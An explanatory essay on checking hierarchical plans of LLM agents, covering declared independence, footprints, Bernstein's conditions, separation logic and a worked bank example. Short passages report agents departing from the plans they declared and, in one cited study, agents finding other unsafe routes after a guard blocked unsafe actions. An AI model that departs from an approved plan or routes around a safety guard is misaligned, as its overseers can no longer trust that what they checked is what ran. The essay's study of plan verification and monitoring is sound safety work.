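# Declared independence between subtasks and the checking of hierarchical agent plans

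## Hierarchical plans and what it means to check one

A hierarchical plan is a tree. The whole task is at the top, its subtasks are below it, some of these split again, and single actions are at the bottom. AI agents built on large language models (LLMs) now make these plans for work such as researching a market, repairing software or handling a bank customer's request, and they often run several branches at the same time. A checker must judge whether the plan is acceptable. The checker may be a proof tool, a test, a program that monitors the run, another model or a person.

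Checking gets hard because subtasks can interfere with one another. Three subtasks can run in six orders, and ten can run in more than 3.6 million, even leaving aside runs that overlap in time. A plan can reduce the number of orders to check by stating which subtasks cannot affect one another, which is called declared independence. If the statement is true, the checker can examine those subtasks one by one and combine the results, but most of the difficulty is in establishing whether it is true.

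### Agents, tools and state

An LLM on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it lets that text have effects. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". In each turn of the loop, the model reads the task and the record of what has happened so far, then writes a request to use a particular tool with particular inputs. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the record. The model reads the result and either writes another request or stops. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs this process, and "workflow" for those in which a programmer set the path in advance. A checker can inspect a workflow's fixed path once, but an agent may take a new path every time it runs.

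A tool is a function that outside software makes available to the model, such as looking up an account or sending an email. A tool call is one use of a tool. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, gives each tool a unique name and a description of the inputs it accepts.

Some calls only look something up, while others change something. Everything that calls can read or change makes up the state of the world, or the state. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents' plans, describes an agent as a model, a set of tools, and an environment, such as a database, that the tools may read from or write to. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pattern to test customer-support agents in a simulated bank, where the state consists of the bank's database and the conversation history. The agent cannot open the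 database, so it has to act through tools and infer what the database contains from what they return. A task in this bank needs between 1 and 33 tool calls, 9.5 on average, so later calls may well read records that the agent's earlier calls altered.

### Plans as trees

An agent's plan can start as a sequence of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, counts delegating a subtask as an action, along with tool calls. Whoever receives the subtask makes a plan for it, which turns the sequence into a tree.

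*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) provides a simple example, in which a web-browsing agent has to find the GameStop shop nearest to a given postcode, with its opening hours, and set it as the home store on the company's site. The upper level of the plan is a list of subgoals, and below each subgoal is a series of clicks and typing. A task can be correctly divided in more than one way, and a checker has to work with whichever division the planner chooses. Across the benchmark, plans based on human experts' annotations averaged about 3 subgoals and 7 actions, while plans that the model gpt-5-nano wrote in ordinary English averaged 5.5 subgoals and 12 actions.

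One reason to divide a task into subtasks is speed. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent starts three to five subagents at once, each of which works on its own part of the question and runs several tools in parallel. Anthropic reports that this shortened research on complex queries by up to 90%. Some products also let a plan record which parts must wait. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes an experimental feature of Anthropic's coding agent in which several agents share a task list. A task can depend on others, and no agent can claim it until those are complete. A task with no recorded dependency is free to start, whether the planner judged it independent or forgot to record a dependency.

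Tree-shaped plans are much older than LLMs. In automated planning, the branch of AI that computes courses of action, they are called hierarchical task networks, and *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Georgievski and Aiello, 2014) traces them to NOAH, a planner from 1975. This kind of planner distinguishes primitive tasks, which a machine can execute directly, from compound tasks, which it cannot. It has a library of "methods", which are ways to replace a compound task with a network of smaller tasks, and it applies them until only primitive tasks remain. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) depicts the result as a tree with the primitive tasks as leaves and the compound tasks as the nodes above them.

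A classical hierarchical planner takes its methods from a prewritten library, whereas an LLM agent can decide how to divide a task as it works. A prewritten library does not guarantee correct plans either. In 2000 the International Planning Competition disqualified SHOP, one of the best-known hierarchical planners, on the grounds that its library was badly written and its plans did not solve the problems.

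### Preconditions and postconditions

To check a step, a checker needs a description of what the step requires and what it achieves. One example is paying a bill online, and He and colleagues also use a payment tool as an example. The amount must be positive and the payment method valid. These are preconditions, which must hold before the step starts. The postcondition is what the step guarantees when it ends, in this case that the customer has a confirmation number. The preconditions and postcondition together form a contract.

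Classical planning writes this down exactly. A state *s* is a set of facts. An action is applicable in *s* if every fact it needs is in the set and every fact it rules out is missing. Executing the action removes some facts (call them *eff*⁻) and adds others (*eff*⁺), so that the new state is

(*s* \ *eff*⁻) ∪ *eff*⁺

The new state is the old state with the facts that the action makes false removed and the facts that it makes true added. Paying a bill removes "unpaid" and adds "paid". All other facts carry over unchanged, which is a strong assumption about real software. The payment also lowers a bank balance, and a contract that lists only the confirmation number omits that change. Programmers call a change beyond the result that a tool returns a side effect.

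According to *HDDL* (2019), which sets out a language for describing hierarchical planning problems, compound tasks in the standard formalism have no preconditions or effects of their own, although many variants add them. Without them, a checker can't check a branch of the plan as a unit and must read the steps at its leaves. He and colleagues therefore attach a contract to every sub-plan. Their sub-plan for cancelling an airline booking requires a valid reservation number and ends with the reservation either cancelled or, if the airline's policy forbids cancellation, unchanged. A larger plan can then use the sub-plan as a single tool, and a proof tool can reason from the contract alone.

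### When a checker looks, and what it asks

A checker can examine a plan before the agent carries it out, during the run, or afterwards. Checking beforehand can stop a bad plan before it does anything irreversible, but it requires the complete plan, and many agents plan as they go. Checking during the run works for these agents because the checker inspects each call just before it executes, but it cannot inspect calls the agent has not yet chosen. Checking afterwards covers the whole record but comes too late to prevent harm. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check before execution, 8 during it and 6 after it; the rest do not check at a definite point.

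Soteria combines the first two. In a worked example, an airline's policy requires the agent to check, before it cancels a reservation, that the customer has not flown any of the flights. One plan is to look up the booking, confirm that it is less than 24 hours old and cancel it, without asking about flown flights. Soteria's verifier rejects this plan before any tool runs. A separate monitor inspects every tool call during the run, since the LLM that carries out an approved plan may deviate from it.

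Agents often depart from the plans they declare. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then gave each plan back to the same model to carry out step by step, with nothing to enforce it. A run counted as faithful if all the planned steps that the researchers could score appeared in the planned order, even with extra actions in between. On three sets of test tasks, only 12% to 45% of runs were faithful, depending on the model and the set; on a fourth, the range was 42% to 68%. Agents were less faithful to long plans. On one set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73% of its shortest plans but only 6% of those with more than ten steps. An agent that departs from its plan can still finish the task, but the checker has then assessed a plan that the agent didn't follow.

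After a run, the final state is usually better evidence than the agent's own report. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents 507 simulated office tasks, such as refunds, bookings and insurance claims, and grades each run mainly by the records it left behind. A run fails if it misses a required change or makes an extra one. Claude Opus 5, the best model on single attempts, passed 66.5% of the tasks. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid calls that had changed records, so a checker that looked only at the calls or only at the closing message could easily have passed them.

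Whenever a plan is checked, it helps to be clear about whether the check is meant to show that each subtask does its job, that the subtasks together achieve the parent task, or that the whole obeys the rules. A plan can easily pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, an agent that finds the nearest GameStop and reads off its opening hours has completed two subgoals, but it has still failed the task if its plan left out a required step, setting the home store. Aghzal and colleagues score the levels separately for this kind of reason. A model judges each subgoal from the state of the page, and a separate judgement covers the user's original instruction.

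Rules can concern several calls at once. The airline's rule about flown flights relates a cancellation to an earlier lookup, and the cancellation's inputs alone don't show whether the lookup took place. Enforcing rules also doesn't ensure that agents complete their tasks. Dantas and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one study and needs to be replicated. The trade-off between safety and task success also may not be inevitable, since on 207 tasks Soteria had no rule violations and its success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best competing method.

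### A constructed example: the customer who moves house

The following example is invented, but each part of it is ordinary bank business. A customer tells her bank that she has moved and asks it to change her address, send her a new card, and tell her what she spent from March to May. The bank's agent divides the task into three subtasks.

| Subtask | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
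| A. Update the postal address | The customer has proved her identity and given a full address | Her record holds the new address |
| B. Send a new card to the address on file | Her account is open and her record holds an address | A card is on its way to the address on file |
| C. Compile a spending report | The transactions for March to May are complete | A correct report is on her screen |

These look like three separate jobs. They use different tools and produce different things, and no row of the table refers to another. A hasty planner would give each one to a subagent and start all three at once.

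Suppose B runs first. It reads the customer's old address and sends the card there, and then A updates the record. Both subtasks pass their checks, because the record now holds the new address and the card went to the address that was on file when B read it. The parent task still fails, because the address "on file" is the field that A writes, and B read it before A changed it.

C has no such connection to A or B. The months it covers are over, so nothing A or B does can alter their transactions, and C produces the same report whenever it runs. Displaying the report on a screen doesn't change the address or the card.

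The natural repair, making B wait for A, gets the card to the right house but may break the law. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Identity Theft Red Flags* (2007) binds national banks, among others. If a bank receives a change of address and then, within a period of at least 30 days, a request for an additional or replacement card on the same account, it may not issue the card until it has assessed whether the change of address is valid. It can notify the customer at her former address and give her a ready way to report a false change, or it can validate the address when the change first comes in. The check is needed because a thief who wanted her card would make the same two requests in the same order. Neither the contracts of A and B nor an added arrow from A to B includes this rule.

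So a checker that examined each subtask separately would correctly pass C but wrongly pass A and B. Examining all the subtasks together can catch both problems, but the work grows with every subtask the agent adds. When can a checker examine A, B and C separately?

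## What it means for two subtasks to be independent

Subtask C, the spending report, is independent of A and B in the sense that neither can change what C reads or produces, so a checker can examine C separately. The word "independent" has at least three other senses. A planner may call two subtasks independent because the dependency graph, which has an arrow wherever one subtask must come after another, has no arrow between them. A mathematician may mean that they commute, meaning that either order gives the same result. A statistician means that an error in one subtask does not change the probability of an error in the other. Two subtasks can be independent in one sense but not another, and a checker that confuses these senses will accept plans it should reject.

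### Arrows, footprints, order and errors

The hasty planner in the bank example drew no arrow between the address update (A) and the new card (B), although B reads the address that A writes. A missing arrow may mean only that the planner overlooked a dependency.

Even when the graph is complete, two subtasks with no arrow between them may be dependent. Suppose the bank adds a subtask D, which tells the customer when her card will arrive. D reads the card order that B creates and nothing that A writes, so the graph has an arrow from A to B and another from B to D, but none from A to D. D must still come after A. The scheduling software therefore has to look for a path of any length between two subtasks, not just a direct arrow.

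A subtask's footprint is the set of things it reads and the set of things it writes, including files, records and outside services. The address is in the footprints of both A and B. Two subtasks interfere when one writes something that the other reads or writes. If neither does, their footprints count as disjoint here, even if both read the same thing. This is the most useful sense of "independent" for a checker because comparing two lists is easy.

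Subtasks with overlapping footprints sometimes commute anyway. Temple University's *CIS 4307*, lecture notes on operating systems, includes the example of an account that holds $1,000 and receives deposits of $100 and $1,000. Each deposit reads the balance, adds to it and stores the sum, so both read and write the same number. The account ends up with $2,100 whichever deposit goes first.

Two deposits to the same account produce the same balance in either order only if one finishes before the other starts. Suppose a $100 deposit reads the balance of $1,000, and then a $1,000 deposit runs from start to finish. The $100 deposit then stores $1,100, and the customer loses $1,000. Two subtasks with three steps each can interleave in 20 ways, and in only two of these does one subtask finish before the other begins. Commutation guarantees the same result for those two, while disjoint footprints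 guarantee it for all 20. Computer scientists call a parallel run serializable if its outcome equals that of running the same subtasks one after another in some order. The run that loses $1,000 isn't serializable, and a database can prevent it by carrying out each deposit as a single step that nothing can interrupt.

Commutation is also hard to establish. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they commute, and the answer may depend on the starting state. Two $60 withdrawals commute if the account holds $200, but not if it holds $100 and the bank refuses overdrafts, because then whichever comes first succeeds and the other fails.

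LLMs complicate "the same result" because a model may write different text each time it gets the same request. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) treats each model reply as a random draw that belongs to its step, regardless of when the step runs. Two steps then commute if swapping them, with those draws fixed, changes neither the stored data nor the effects visible outside. Fixing the draws is reasonable when a step's prompt contains only its declared inputs. It fails when one agent carries out both subtasks in a single conversation, because the model rereads the conversation before each action and each subtask adds its tool results there, so strictly each subtask writes something that the other reads. Giving each subtask to a subagent with its own conversation avoids this overlap.

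Errors in subtasks with disjoint footprints can still be correlated. Suppose two subagents summarise sales from separate files, and both files contain dates such as 03/04. If the same model runs both subagents and reads this as 4 March when the company means 3 April, both summaries are wrong for the same reason, although neither subagent touched anything that the other used. This affects risk estimates. If each summary is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 1% of the time when the errors are statistically independent, but 10% of the time when every error comes from a shared misreading.

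### Bernstein's conditions

The footprint test is sixty years old. Bernstein (1966), in *Analysis of Programs for Parallel Processing*, written at General Electric, set out conditions that determine whether two successive portions of a program can run in parallel and still produce the same results. The portions can be of any size, so the conditions apply to a pair of large subtasks as well as to a pair of instructions. For two subtasks *a* and *b*, the conditions in their usual modern form are:

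- Write(*a*) ∩ Read(*b*) = ∅, so *b* reads nothing that *a* writes.
- Write(*b*) ∩ Read(*a*) = ∅, so *a* reads nothing that *b* writes.
- Write(*a*) ∩ Write(*b*) = ∅, so they write nothing in common.

The symbol ∩ stands for whatever two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set. If *b* reads something that *a* writes, *b* may get the old value or the new one, depending on the timing. If both write to the same thing, the last to write determines the final value. The conditions don't restrict two reads of the same thing, because reading doesn't change it.

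A subtask that only reads data can still produce a wrong result if it runs while another subtask is changing that data. In an example from Temple University's notes, one activity transfers $100 from an account that holds $1,000 to another that holds $2,000, while a second activity prints both balances. If the report runs after the money has left the first account but before it reaches the second, it shows $900 and $2,000, which is $100 less than the true total. The accounts end up correct, but the report is wrong because it ran during the transfer instead of before or after it.

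The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for independence. Two subtasks that only set the same customer's status to "verified" break the rule against common writes, but the outcome never varies. Temple University's notes call the conditions "informative but too demanding", since many activities have to share data. Failing the conditions therefore shows only that two subtasks might interfere, and a checker then has to order them, lock the shared data or examine them together.

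A passed test also has a limit, because it covers only the subtasks that the checker compares. In another example from the notes, a program stores a value and then sets a flag to show that the value is ready. The two statements use different variables, so they pass the test, and a compiler may treat them as safe to run at the same time. A second program that is waiting for the flag may then read the value before it has been stored. The same problem can arise when an agent writes a report in one subtask and marks a ticket "done" in another. The two footprints are disjoint, but a colleague who opens the report as soon as the ticket changes relies on the report being written first. The dependency graph therefore has to include the colleague's reading as well.

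### The test for agent workflows

Shanghooshabad, who works at JPMorgan Chase, adapts the test to agents. His theory, Functional Agent Operating Procedures (FAOP), describes a workflow as a set of steps with declared inputs and outputs. Each step also names the resources it uses, such as tools, databases, files or models. Read(*a*) contains the step's inputs and every resource it reads. Write(*a*) contains its outputs and every resource it writes, and it includes optional outputs, which the step produces on only some runs. Definition 7 of the theory calls two steps independent, written *a* ⊥ *b*, when

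Write(*a*) ∩ (Read(*b*) ∪ Write(*b*)) = ∅  and  Write(*b*) ∩ Read(*a*) = ∅

where ∪ combines two sets. These are Bernstein's three conditions folded into two. The difference is in what the sets contain, since an agent's step can change things far outside its own program, and the person who writes the footprint may know little about them. Three conventions deal with this.

The test treats an access of unknown mode as a write. If a step uses a tool called "sync_account" and nobody has established whether the tool changes the account, the test treats the step as writing to it. If the tool turns out only to read the account, a step may have waited unnecessarily, but wrongly assuming a read could let two steps run at the same time and corrupt each other's data.

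Two names count as one if they may reach the same data. In Shanghooshabad's example, the banking services core_banking and ledger_svc count as one resource if both can reach the same account records. Without this rule, a step that writes through one service and a step that reads through the other would have disjoint lists but still interfere.

The convention on shared reads goes beyond Bernstein's conditions. Two steps that read the same resource count as independent only if both get the same version of it, such as a fixed snapshot. In the theory's worked example, a workflow that issues monthly account statements reads a customer's transactions and her accrued interest from a bank's ledger in two steps. If another user of the ledger corrects a transaction between the reads, the statement may list the old transaction beside the new interest. With the steps reversed, it would list the old interest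 beside the corrected transaction, so the order matters even though neither step writes anything.

Software can then build the dependency graph from the footprints. It compares every pair of steps in a sequence and draws an arrow from the earlier step to the later one if the pair fails the test. Ten steps make 45 pairs, which are easy for a computer to check but a lot for a planner to consider one by one. Steps with no path between them can swap places or run in parallel. Shanghooshabad proves that such changes preserve a workflow's behaviour if the footprints are truthful.

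### The test on the bank example

For the customer who has moved house, the footprints might look like this:

| Subtask | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| A. Update the postal address | customer number, result of the identity check, address she gave | address on file |
| B. Send a new card | customer number, account status, address on file | card order |
| C. Compile a spending report | customer number, transactions for March to May | report on her screen |

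A and B are not independent, because Write(A) and Read(B) both contain the address on file, and one item shared between those sets is enough to fail the test. A and C are independent, because C neither reads nor writes the address on file and A does not read the report. B and C are also independent, because C does not use the card order and B does not use the report. All three subtasks read the customer number, but this does not make them dependent as long as the number stays the same during the run.

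The result lets the bank draw an arrow between A and B, but not choose its direction, because the test is symmetrical. FAOP takes the direction from the order in which the workflow lists the steps. If the planner listed the card before the address, the software would keep that order and send the card to the old house, so someone who knows what the customer wants has to get the order right.

Tools must also use the same name for the same field. Suppose A's tool calls a field "postal_address" and B's tool calls it "delivery_address", but both names refer to the same entry in the bank's database. A program that compares the names finds no overlap and treats A and B as independent. The naming convention catches this only if somebody knows that both names refer to one field. FAOP therefore requires every name in a workflow to come from a controlled vocabulary, so whoever maintains the vocabulary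 has to identify such duplicates.

The result also depends on how specific the names in the footprints are. Suppose the bank charges a fee for the new card, so B also writes a transaction dated today. If the footprints have a separate entry for "transactions for March to May", B and C remain independent, but if they have only "transactions", B and C fail the test. If the footprints name only whole systems, and A writes to core_banking while B and C read from it, the test makes C wait for A unnecessarily. Broad names are quick to write and err on the safe side, but they can remove most of the independence that makes separate checking worthwhile. Specific names preserve that independence, but someone has to know which records each tool reads and writes.

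### Three ways for a plan to convey independence

FAOP relies on annotation. Whoever writes a step also writes down its footprint, and software works out which steps are independent. The main argument for annotation is that people describe one step at a time and never have to judge whether two steps are independent. If a step changes, its author updates one footprint and the software redraws the arrows. A checker can also see why two steps passed and challenge an entry. But the annotations take work, and they may be false. Shanghooshabad's compiler checks the declared labels, not the code behind them. He has not yet reported an empirical study, so nobody knows how often people get footprints right or how many steps in real workflows are independent.

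A plan can also express independence through a global protocol, a single text that sets out which agent does what and who sends which message to whom. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) presents a language for writing such protocols. A message sequence chart is a standard diagram from telecommunications, with a vertical line for each participant and arrows between the lines for messages. One event must precede another if it comes earlier on the same line or if a chain of messages leads from it to the other. Events with no such connection can happen at the same time, so a reader or a program can find the concurrency without labels.

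Their introductory example has a planner, a human reviewer, an executor and an orchestrator. When a plan needs review, the planner sends it to the reviewer and then immediately to the executor. The reviewer and executor exchange no messages, so they can work in parallel. Both send their results to the orchestrator, which waits for both before writing a summary. The chart also makes it easy to see that the reviewer's critique can influence the summary but can't stop the executor, which may have finished by then. This is a questionable choice, and a designer who wants approval first can put a message from the reviewer before the execution. The agents' programs will keep that order.

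The software derives each agent's program from the protocol, adding messages where an agent would otherwise not know what to expect. In the example, the executor's result may reach the orchestrator before the critique does, so the planner also tells the orchestrator whether a review is under way. Bollig and colleagues proved, with a computer check of every result, that the derived programs never deadlock, meaning that the agents never get stuck waiting for one another. The guarantee also covers well-formed protocols that an LLM writes during a run. This is a strong argument for deriving the programs, because an LLM that wrote them directly would have to match every message sent with a message received, in every branch.

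However, a protocol is evidence of independence only for interactions that pass through it. Each agent has its own variables and shares data by sending messages, so two agents cannot interfere through a variable. They can still interfere through their tools, which the language treats as opaque. If the reviewer and the executor both edited the same file, the chart would look the same. Its concurrency is therefore closer to a missing arrow than to disjoint footprints, although its arrows are more dependable than a planner's notes because the agents' programs follow them. A designer could cover the tools too by adding footprints to the actions in a chart.

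The easiest way to convey independence is to list only the dependencies. The planner records the ones it knows of, and the software treats every other pair of subtasks as independent. The shared task list in Anthropic's coding agent works this way. Planners already produce such lists, nobody has to describe any tool, and a person can easily read a short list. This approach suits subtasks that only look things up, such as several web searches for one research question, because no search writes anything that another one reads. It is riskier when subtasks change files or records, because the software lets a subtask start if no dependency is listed, even when the planner has missed one. Under FAOP, by contrast, an access of unknown mode is a reason to wait.

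A plan declares two subtasks independent only if it says so in a form that a checker can read, so omitting a dependency is not enough. A task list could come closer with a small change, by requiring a dependency entry for every task and allowing "depends on nothing" as an answer. A blank entry would then mean that the planner had not considered the task's dependencies, and the software could hold the task back until it had. The planner could still be wrong, and without footprints a checker would have nothing to test the answer against.

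## Why independence lets a checker take one subtask at a time

Separate checking rests on an argument with four premises. Take a parent task that consists only of the bank's address update (A) and spending report (C), and suppose that both preconditions hold when the two start. The parent task succeeds, however A and C overlap in time, if:

1. each subtask meets its contract when it runs alone;
2. the footprints are disjoint, where everything a contract mentions counts as something its subtask reads;
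3. the declared footprints are true;
4. the postconditions together imply the parent's goal.

C reads nothing that A writes, so it always reads the same values as if A had never started. It therefore takes the same actions and writes the same report as when the checker examined it alone. A doesn't overwrite the report, so the report is still correct when both have finished. The same reasoning applies to A with the roles reversed. So both postconditions hold at the end, and by the last premise the parent's goal holds too.

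### What fails without each premise

An independent subtask can still be wrong by itself. If the reporting tool leaves out refunds, C produces a wrong report whether or not A is running.

When footprints overlap, one subtask can undo the result of another that met its contract. Suppose B's contract requires the new card to be on its way to the address on file. If the bank sends the card (B) before A changes the address, B meets its contract, but after A runs, the card is on its way to the old address, even though nobody has touched it. A subtask's footprint therefore has to include what its contract mentions, as well as what the subtask uses while it runs.

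A false declaration does the same damage and is harder to notice. Suppose the reporting tool also logs each report's date in the customer's record by reading the whole record, adding the date and saving everything again. Its declared footprint lists only the screen. If A changes the address after C reads the record but before C saves it, C restores the old address. A and C each pass when the checker runs them alone, and nothing in their declared footprints shows that it should run them together.

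Finally, all the subtasks can succeed without achieving the parent task, as when the GameStop plan leaves out the home store. Two subagents that are each allowed to spend up to $600 can keep to their contracts and still exceed a joint budget of $1,000.

### The frame rule

Computer scientists worked out a precise version of this argument for ordinary programs around 2000. Reynolds's *Separation Logic* (2002) surveys the logic that he, Peter O'Hearn and others developed for programs that change data in shared memory. In this logic, a contract is written in the standard notation {P} S {Q}, which means that if the precondition P holds when program S starts, then S runs without a memory fault and, if it finishes, the postcondition Q holds.

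Separation logic adds a stricter kind of "and". The formula P ∗ R, read as "P and separately R", is true if the memory splits into two parts with no cell in common, one making P true and the other R. Repeating a fact makes no difference with the ordinary "and", but "cell x holds 1 ∗ cell x holds 1" is always false because x cannot be in both parts.

The frame rule is then:

From {P} S {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} S {Q ∗ R}, provided S changes no variable that R mentions.

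Anything true of the things S does not touch stays true while S runs. Once a checker has proved that A replaces the old address, it can add "the transactions for March to May are complete" to both the precondition and the postcondition of A's contract without examining A again.

Reynolds shows why an older, similar rule that used the ordinary "and" fails. Setting cell x to 4 makes "x holds 4" true. The older rule would let a checker add "y holds 3" to the conditions before and after that step, but if x and y are two names for the same cell, y now holds 4. The separating "and" rules this out because it requires x and y to lie in different parts of memory. The same error occurs with agents' tools when two of them use different names for one database field.

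The proof that the frame rule is sound relies on strict contracts. A program breaks its contract if it touches existing memory that its precondition does not cover, even if it computes the right answer. Suppose the memory is split into one part that satisfies P and another that satisfies R. If S faulted in the whole memory, it would also fault when given only the first part, which its contract rules out. If S finishes, it has changed the first part exactly as it would have if run there alone, and the second part is unchanged. Q therefore holds of the first part and R of the second.

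This strictness means that whoever proves a contract in separation logic also proves the footprint. For an agent's tools, a contract usually comes without proof of the footprint, because the checker cannot see the code. *Uniqueness is Separation* (O'Connor, Linares Arévalo and Rizkallah, 2023) addresses a similar gap in the programming language Cogent. Cogent's compiler guarantees that data do not interfere, but Cogent programs can also call outside code written in C. One condition on that code, called "inertia", is that any memory location a function neither receives nor returns must hold the same value afterwards. Somebody has to prove this by hand for each piece of C code, and an agent's tools need some equivalent evidence.

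O'Hearn (2019), in an article also called *Separation Logic*, explains that the frame rule is named after the frame problem in artificial intelligence, which is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone. Classical planners assume that all other facts stay the same. The frame rule gives a reason to believe that assumption, and it has worked on large programs. Infer, an analysis tool based on separation logic, was catching thousands of bugs a month at Facebook before the code reached users, although it looks for particular kinds of error and does not prove programs fully correct.

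The ordinary frame rule covers facts about a single run. Some requirements compare runs, such as a rule that a public report must be the same whatever the confidential data contain. Gospodinov, Müller and Dardinier (2026), in *Hyper Separation Logic*, prove a frame rule for these requirements under extra conditions. For example, the added fact R may not assert that some run exists, because S might never finish, leaving no final state. A checker therefore shouldn't assume that a confidentiality rule carries over from a subtask to the whole plan as easily as a statement about an address does.

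### The rule for parallel composition

Jones (2014), in *Concurrency, Rely/Guarantee and Separation Logic*, describes the aim for programs that run in parallel: one would like to join their preconditions and join their postconditions. Concurrent separation logic allows this when the programs use separate data. With S₁ ∥ S₂ for the two programs running in parallel, the rule is:

From {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, infer {P₁ ∗ P₂} S₁ ∥ S₂ {Q₁ ∗ Q₂}.

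If two programs each get their own piece of the state, a checker can prove each contract separately, and both postconditions hold at the end. Brookes and O'Hearn point out in *Concurrent Separation Logic* (2016) that this rule fails if the conditions on the two pieces are joined with an ordinary "and", because the pieces could then overlap and one program could change data that the proof about the other depends on.

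Their example is a sorting program that splits a list in half, sorts both halves in parallel and merges them. The proof takes a few lines because each half is a separate piece of memory. Some older systems could not express the program, because they treated the whole list as a single variable that both sorts were changing. An agent's checker has the same problem when a footprint has one entry for "transactions" instead of a separate entry for each month. Other older systems could handle the program, but only with a long proof that described and ruled out every possible interference.

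In this basic form, the rule is stricter than the footprint test about data in shared memory, because two programs cannot both read the same cell. Later versions relax this by letting a program read a cell if it holds part of the permission for that cell, and write to it only if it holds all of the permission. All three bank subtasks could then read the customer number.

The rule is short, but proving it sound was hard. O'Hearn worked on the proof for several months in 2001 and 2002 without getting close, and then asked Brookes for help. The difficulty came from programs that hand data to one another while they run, which keeps changing how the state is divided. In a central step of his proof, Brookes showed that if two programs don't race for the same data, any overlapping run of them can be split into a separate run of each, except for their interactions through protected shared data. This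 formalizes the claim that C does the same thing beside A as it does alone.

The pieces must also come from one consistent division of the state. In *Scenes*, Foster, Isasa and Pardillo Laursen (2026) define two parts of a state as independent if overwriting one and then the other gives the same result in either order. They use a proof assistant to derive rules for parallel programs from this definition. For example, one can change the x-coordinate of a point on a map without changing its y-coordinate, and its distance from the origin without changing its angle, but changing x usually changes the distance too. Likewise, an agent that edits the lines of an invoice also changes its total, even if the two are listed separately in the footprints.

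### The argument for agent workflows

Shanghooshabad gives a version of this argument in FAOP, a theory of agent workflows. If step *a* starts in state σ, then δ(*a*, σ) is everything it writes, and the resulting state is σ ⊎ δ(*a*, σ). The operator ⊎ merges two records, keeping the right-hand record's value for any field that both contain.

The framing lemma covers a step *b* that reads nothing *a* writes. If Write(*a*) ∩ Read(*b*) = ∅, then

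δ(*b*, σ ⊎ δ(*a*, σ)) = δ(*b*, σ)

so *b* writes the same thing whether or not *a* has run first. Anything a checker has established about *b*'s output from σ is still true after *a*.

The proof that independent steps commute needs only two more lines. Running *a* and then *b* gives

σ ⊎ δ(*a*, σ) ⊎ δ(*b*, σ ⊎ δ(*a*, σ)) = σ ⊎ δ(*a*, σ) ⊎ δ(*b*, σ)

by the lemma. Running *b* first gives σ ⊎ δ(*b*, σ) ⊎ δ(*a*, σ), by the same lemma with the steps exchanged. These differ only in the order of the last two records, and since *a* and *b* write no field in common, the order makes no difference. The proof uses each of Bernstein's three conditions exactly once: one for what *b* reads, one for what *a* reads, and one for the merge.

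Shanghooshabad's proof defines a parallel run as this same merged result, so it doesn't cover two large steps that interleave. Brookes's proof covers that case for programs. FAOP reduces the gap by splitting workflows until each step has at most one outside effect, such as one database query or one model call.

The theorem also depends on truthful declarations of outside resources and on three honesty conditions. Condition A1, the honest footprint, requires that a step's output depend only on the fields it declares and the outcome of its own effect. If a step read an undeclared field, its output might change when another step changed that field, and the framing lemma would then be false.

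Under FAOP's rule A2, the model's reply to a step doesn't depend on when the step runs. Once the replies are fixed, every workflow behaves like a deterministic function and the proof holds. Since this is true for any fixed set of replies, reordering independent steps also leaves the probabilities of the outcomes unchanged. A2 would fail if a provider switched to a cheaper model after the first hundred requests, because moving a step could then change which model answered it.

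Under A3, a test that decides between branches may read only stored fields. If a workflow treats angry customers differently, one step asks the model whether the customer is angry and stores the answer, and the test reads that answer. Swapping two steps doesn't require A3, but moving a step into or out of a branch does, because the test must give the same result before and after the move.

FAOP's theorem shows that reordering preserves what a workflow does, but not that the workflow does the right thing. Shanghooshabad plans to extend FAOP to check preconditions and postconditions. For now, a checker that uses FAOP needs evidence from elsewhere that each subtask meets its contract and that the results together achieve the parent's goal.

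### How much work separate checking saves

The steps of two ten-step subtasks can be interleaved in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, one for each choice of which ten of the twenty positions belong to the first subtask. A third subtask of ten steps raises the number to about 5.55 trillion. If the subtasks are independent, all these orderings end in the same state, so the checker can examine each subtask once.

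The number of joint states grows in the same way as the number of orders. Suppose there are three subtasks, each with ten possible local states. A local state records how far the subtask has got and what data it holds. Together the subtasks have 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 joint states, but a checker that takes them separately examines only 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 local states. With ten such subtasks, there are ten billion joint states, but the checker examines only 100 local ones. It must also compare footprints, which takes one quick check for each pair of subtasks.

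These are worst cases, since many joint states may never occur and good verification tools skip orders that obviously lead to the same result. A checker that tests only a few runs never visits most of the states anyway, but independence extends its coverage because its tests of one subtask remain good evidence whatever the others are doing. Separate checking also reduces the work of rechecking after a change. If a planner rewrites one of the three subtasks without changing its contract or footprint, the checker has to re-examine ten states instead of 1,000.

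### Checking a plan against its hierarchy

Even when subtasks are independent, a checker may still need to know whether a plan follows from the hierarchy, meaning that the permitted ways of dividing tasks lead from the top task to these actions. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that this problem is NP-complete. A checker that is given a correct way of dividing the tasks can confirm it quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking a sequence of actions is easy in classical planning, which has no hierarchy, because the checker only has to go through the actions in order, test each precondition and see whether the goal holds at the end.

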